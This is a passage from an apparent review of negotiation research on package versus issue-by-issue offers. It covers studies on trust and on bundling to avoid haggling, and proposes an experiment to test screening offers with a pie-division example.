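The other way is to infer priorities from a series of offers. If Bob asks for both pies, then offers Alice a fifth of the second and later two fifths, but never any of the first, she can guess that he values the first more. If they had discussed only the second pie, she would have learned from the same concessions how much of it he would give up, but nothing about the first.

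Multi-issue offers may also be a result of success rather than its cause, because a pair that has already discovered a good trade through conversation has to state it as a multi-issue offer. Yao and colleagues find the same correlation of 0.31 after allowing for how information sharing relates to joint gains. But this check compares results across samples, so it can't rule out that, within a sample, the pairs that shared more information also made more multi-issue offers.

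Their other two studies concern trust. In one, they recorded negotiations between 48 pairs of Chinese senior managers. Managers who trusted others less made more multi-issue offers. Those who made such offers understood the other side's priorities better and reached higher joint gains if they also tended to think holistically, looking at how the parts of a situation relate to each other. In the last study, the researchers varied trust experimentally and found the same pattern. This shows that low trust leads people to make more multi-issue offers. It is weaker evidence that the offers raise joint gains, because the researchers assigned trust and not the offers.

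The example of Alice and Bob helps explain the link with trust. If Bob tells Alice which pie he prefers, she might demand more in return for it. A package offer reveals some of the same information, but it commits Alice to nothing on the first pie unless Bob accepts her terms on the second.

Yao and colleagues are also more cautious than some other writers about menus. In their reading of the experiments, opening with several equivalent packages had largely mixed effects on joint gains.

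### Bundling to avoid haggling

People may also bundle because they dislike bargaining. Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt (2009), in *Costs of Implementation*, tested this with 224 students in pairs. In most conditions, a buyer and a seller could make 30 trades, one after another. A computer drew a new value and cost for each trade and showed them to both sides, so neither had private information about that trade.

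At any point, the pair could agree on a single price for the current trade and all remaining ones. This pooled deal committed them to every trade, including any where the seller's cost turned out to be more than the trade was worth to the buyer. Pairs that pooled therefore gave up a little money on average to avoid further bargaining.

| Condition | Expected cost of pooling | Pairs that pooled, out of 16 |
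|---|---|---|
| Every trade worthwhile | 0 | 12 |
| A few bad trades | 3 cents | 9 |
| More bad trades | 16 cents | 3 |
| A few bad trades, no early finish | 3 cents | 9 |
| More bad trades, face to face | 16 cents | 10 |
| Every trade worthwhile, stakes six times as high | 0 | 8 |
| Every trade worthwhile, only five trades, stakes six times as high | 0 | 1 |

The costs are small compared with the roughly $9 a pair could gain in the first five conditions, but fewer pairs pooled when pooling cost more. With only 16 pairs in each condition, the difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance, but the difference between 12 and 3 is less likely to be.

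Subjects don't seem to have pooled to save time, because just as many pairs pooled in a condition where nobody could leave until every pair had finished. The pooled price wasn't easy to agree on either, since pairs exchanged more offers before settling it than they did for a single trade. Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt conclude that people find repeated bargaining unpleasant, especially face to face. But subjects who sat together could also talk, which may have made it easier to suggest pooling and explain it. The first three conditions in the table used American subjects and the others used Europeans, so in some comparisons nationality changes along with the rules.

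This motive is missing from the models of Fatima and colleagues, in which making an offer takes no effort. It makes negotiators more likely to prefer a package when there are many small issues. It is much weaker with five issues than with thirty, and contract negotiations often have closer to five.

### The missing test

None of these experiments tests the screening offers at the centre of the theory. In Valencia, subjects could make offers at any time, and they traded for money. The pairs studied by Maciejovsky and Wernerfelt knew each other's values. Participants with private score sheets have hidden priorities, but they usually talk freely and don't know how likely each set of priorities is, so the theory can't be used to work out what they should offer. Even when language models played against each other under fixed turns, the hidden information was a buyer's demand rather than which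 issue the other side cared about.

The division between fields may help explain the gap. Chang and colleagues write that economists largely ignore the search for agreements that serve both sides' interests, while management researchers study it separately from the fight over shares. A test of screening has to include both the search and the fight, because Alice uses the same offer to look for a trade and to try to keep most of the gain from it.

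In such a test, pairs would divide shrinking pies in fixed turns. Each subject playing Bob would receive one of two sets of weights, and each subject playing Alice would know the probability of each set. The researcher would randomly assign pairs to make package offers or separate ones. With the numbers from Fatima and colleagues' main example, most Alices should offer three fifths of the first pie and nothing from the second, and one Bob in ten should reject this offer. If the pies are negotiated separately but at the same time, no Bob should reject the equilibrium offer.

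The three-round example, in which Alice values both pies equally and the two Bobs want different ones, would be a harder test of the claim that the package is best for both sides. In theory, Alice gets 1.1 from the package and 1.5 from separate talks, while Bob gets 0.45 from the package and 0.25 from separate talks. But Alice's 1.5 depends on Bob accepting a quarter of each pie, and many people refuse such offers. In the splitting task in Valencia, 56 per cent of subjects would accept half but no less.

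If people in Bob's role insisted on half of each pie in separate talks, Alice would get only 1 and Bob would get 0.5. The package that gives Bob 45 per cent of each pie would then be better for Alice and worse for Bob, which reverses the theoretical ranking for both. Together they would do better still if Bob got the whole of his favourite pie and Alice got the other. Alice would get 1, as in the separate talks, and Bob would get 0.9, but Alice would have to find out which pie he preferred.
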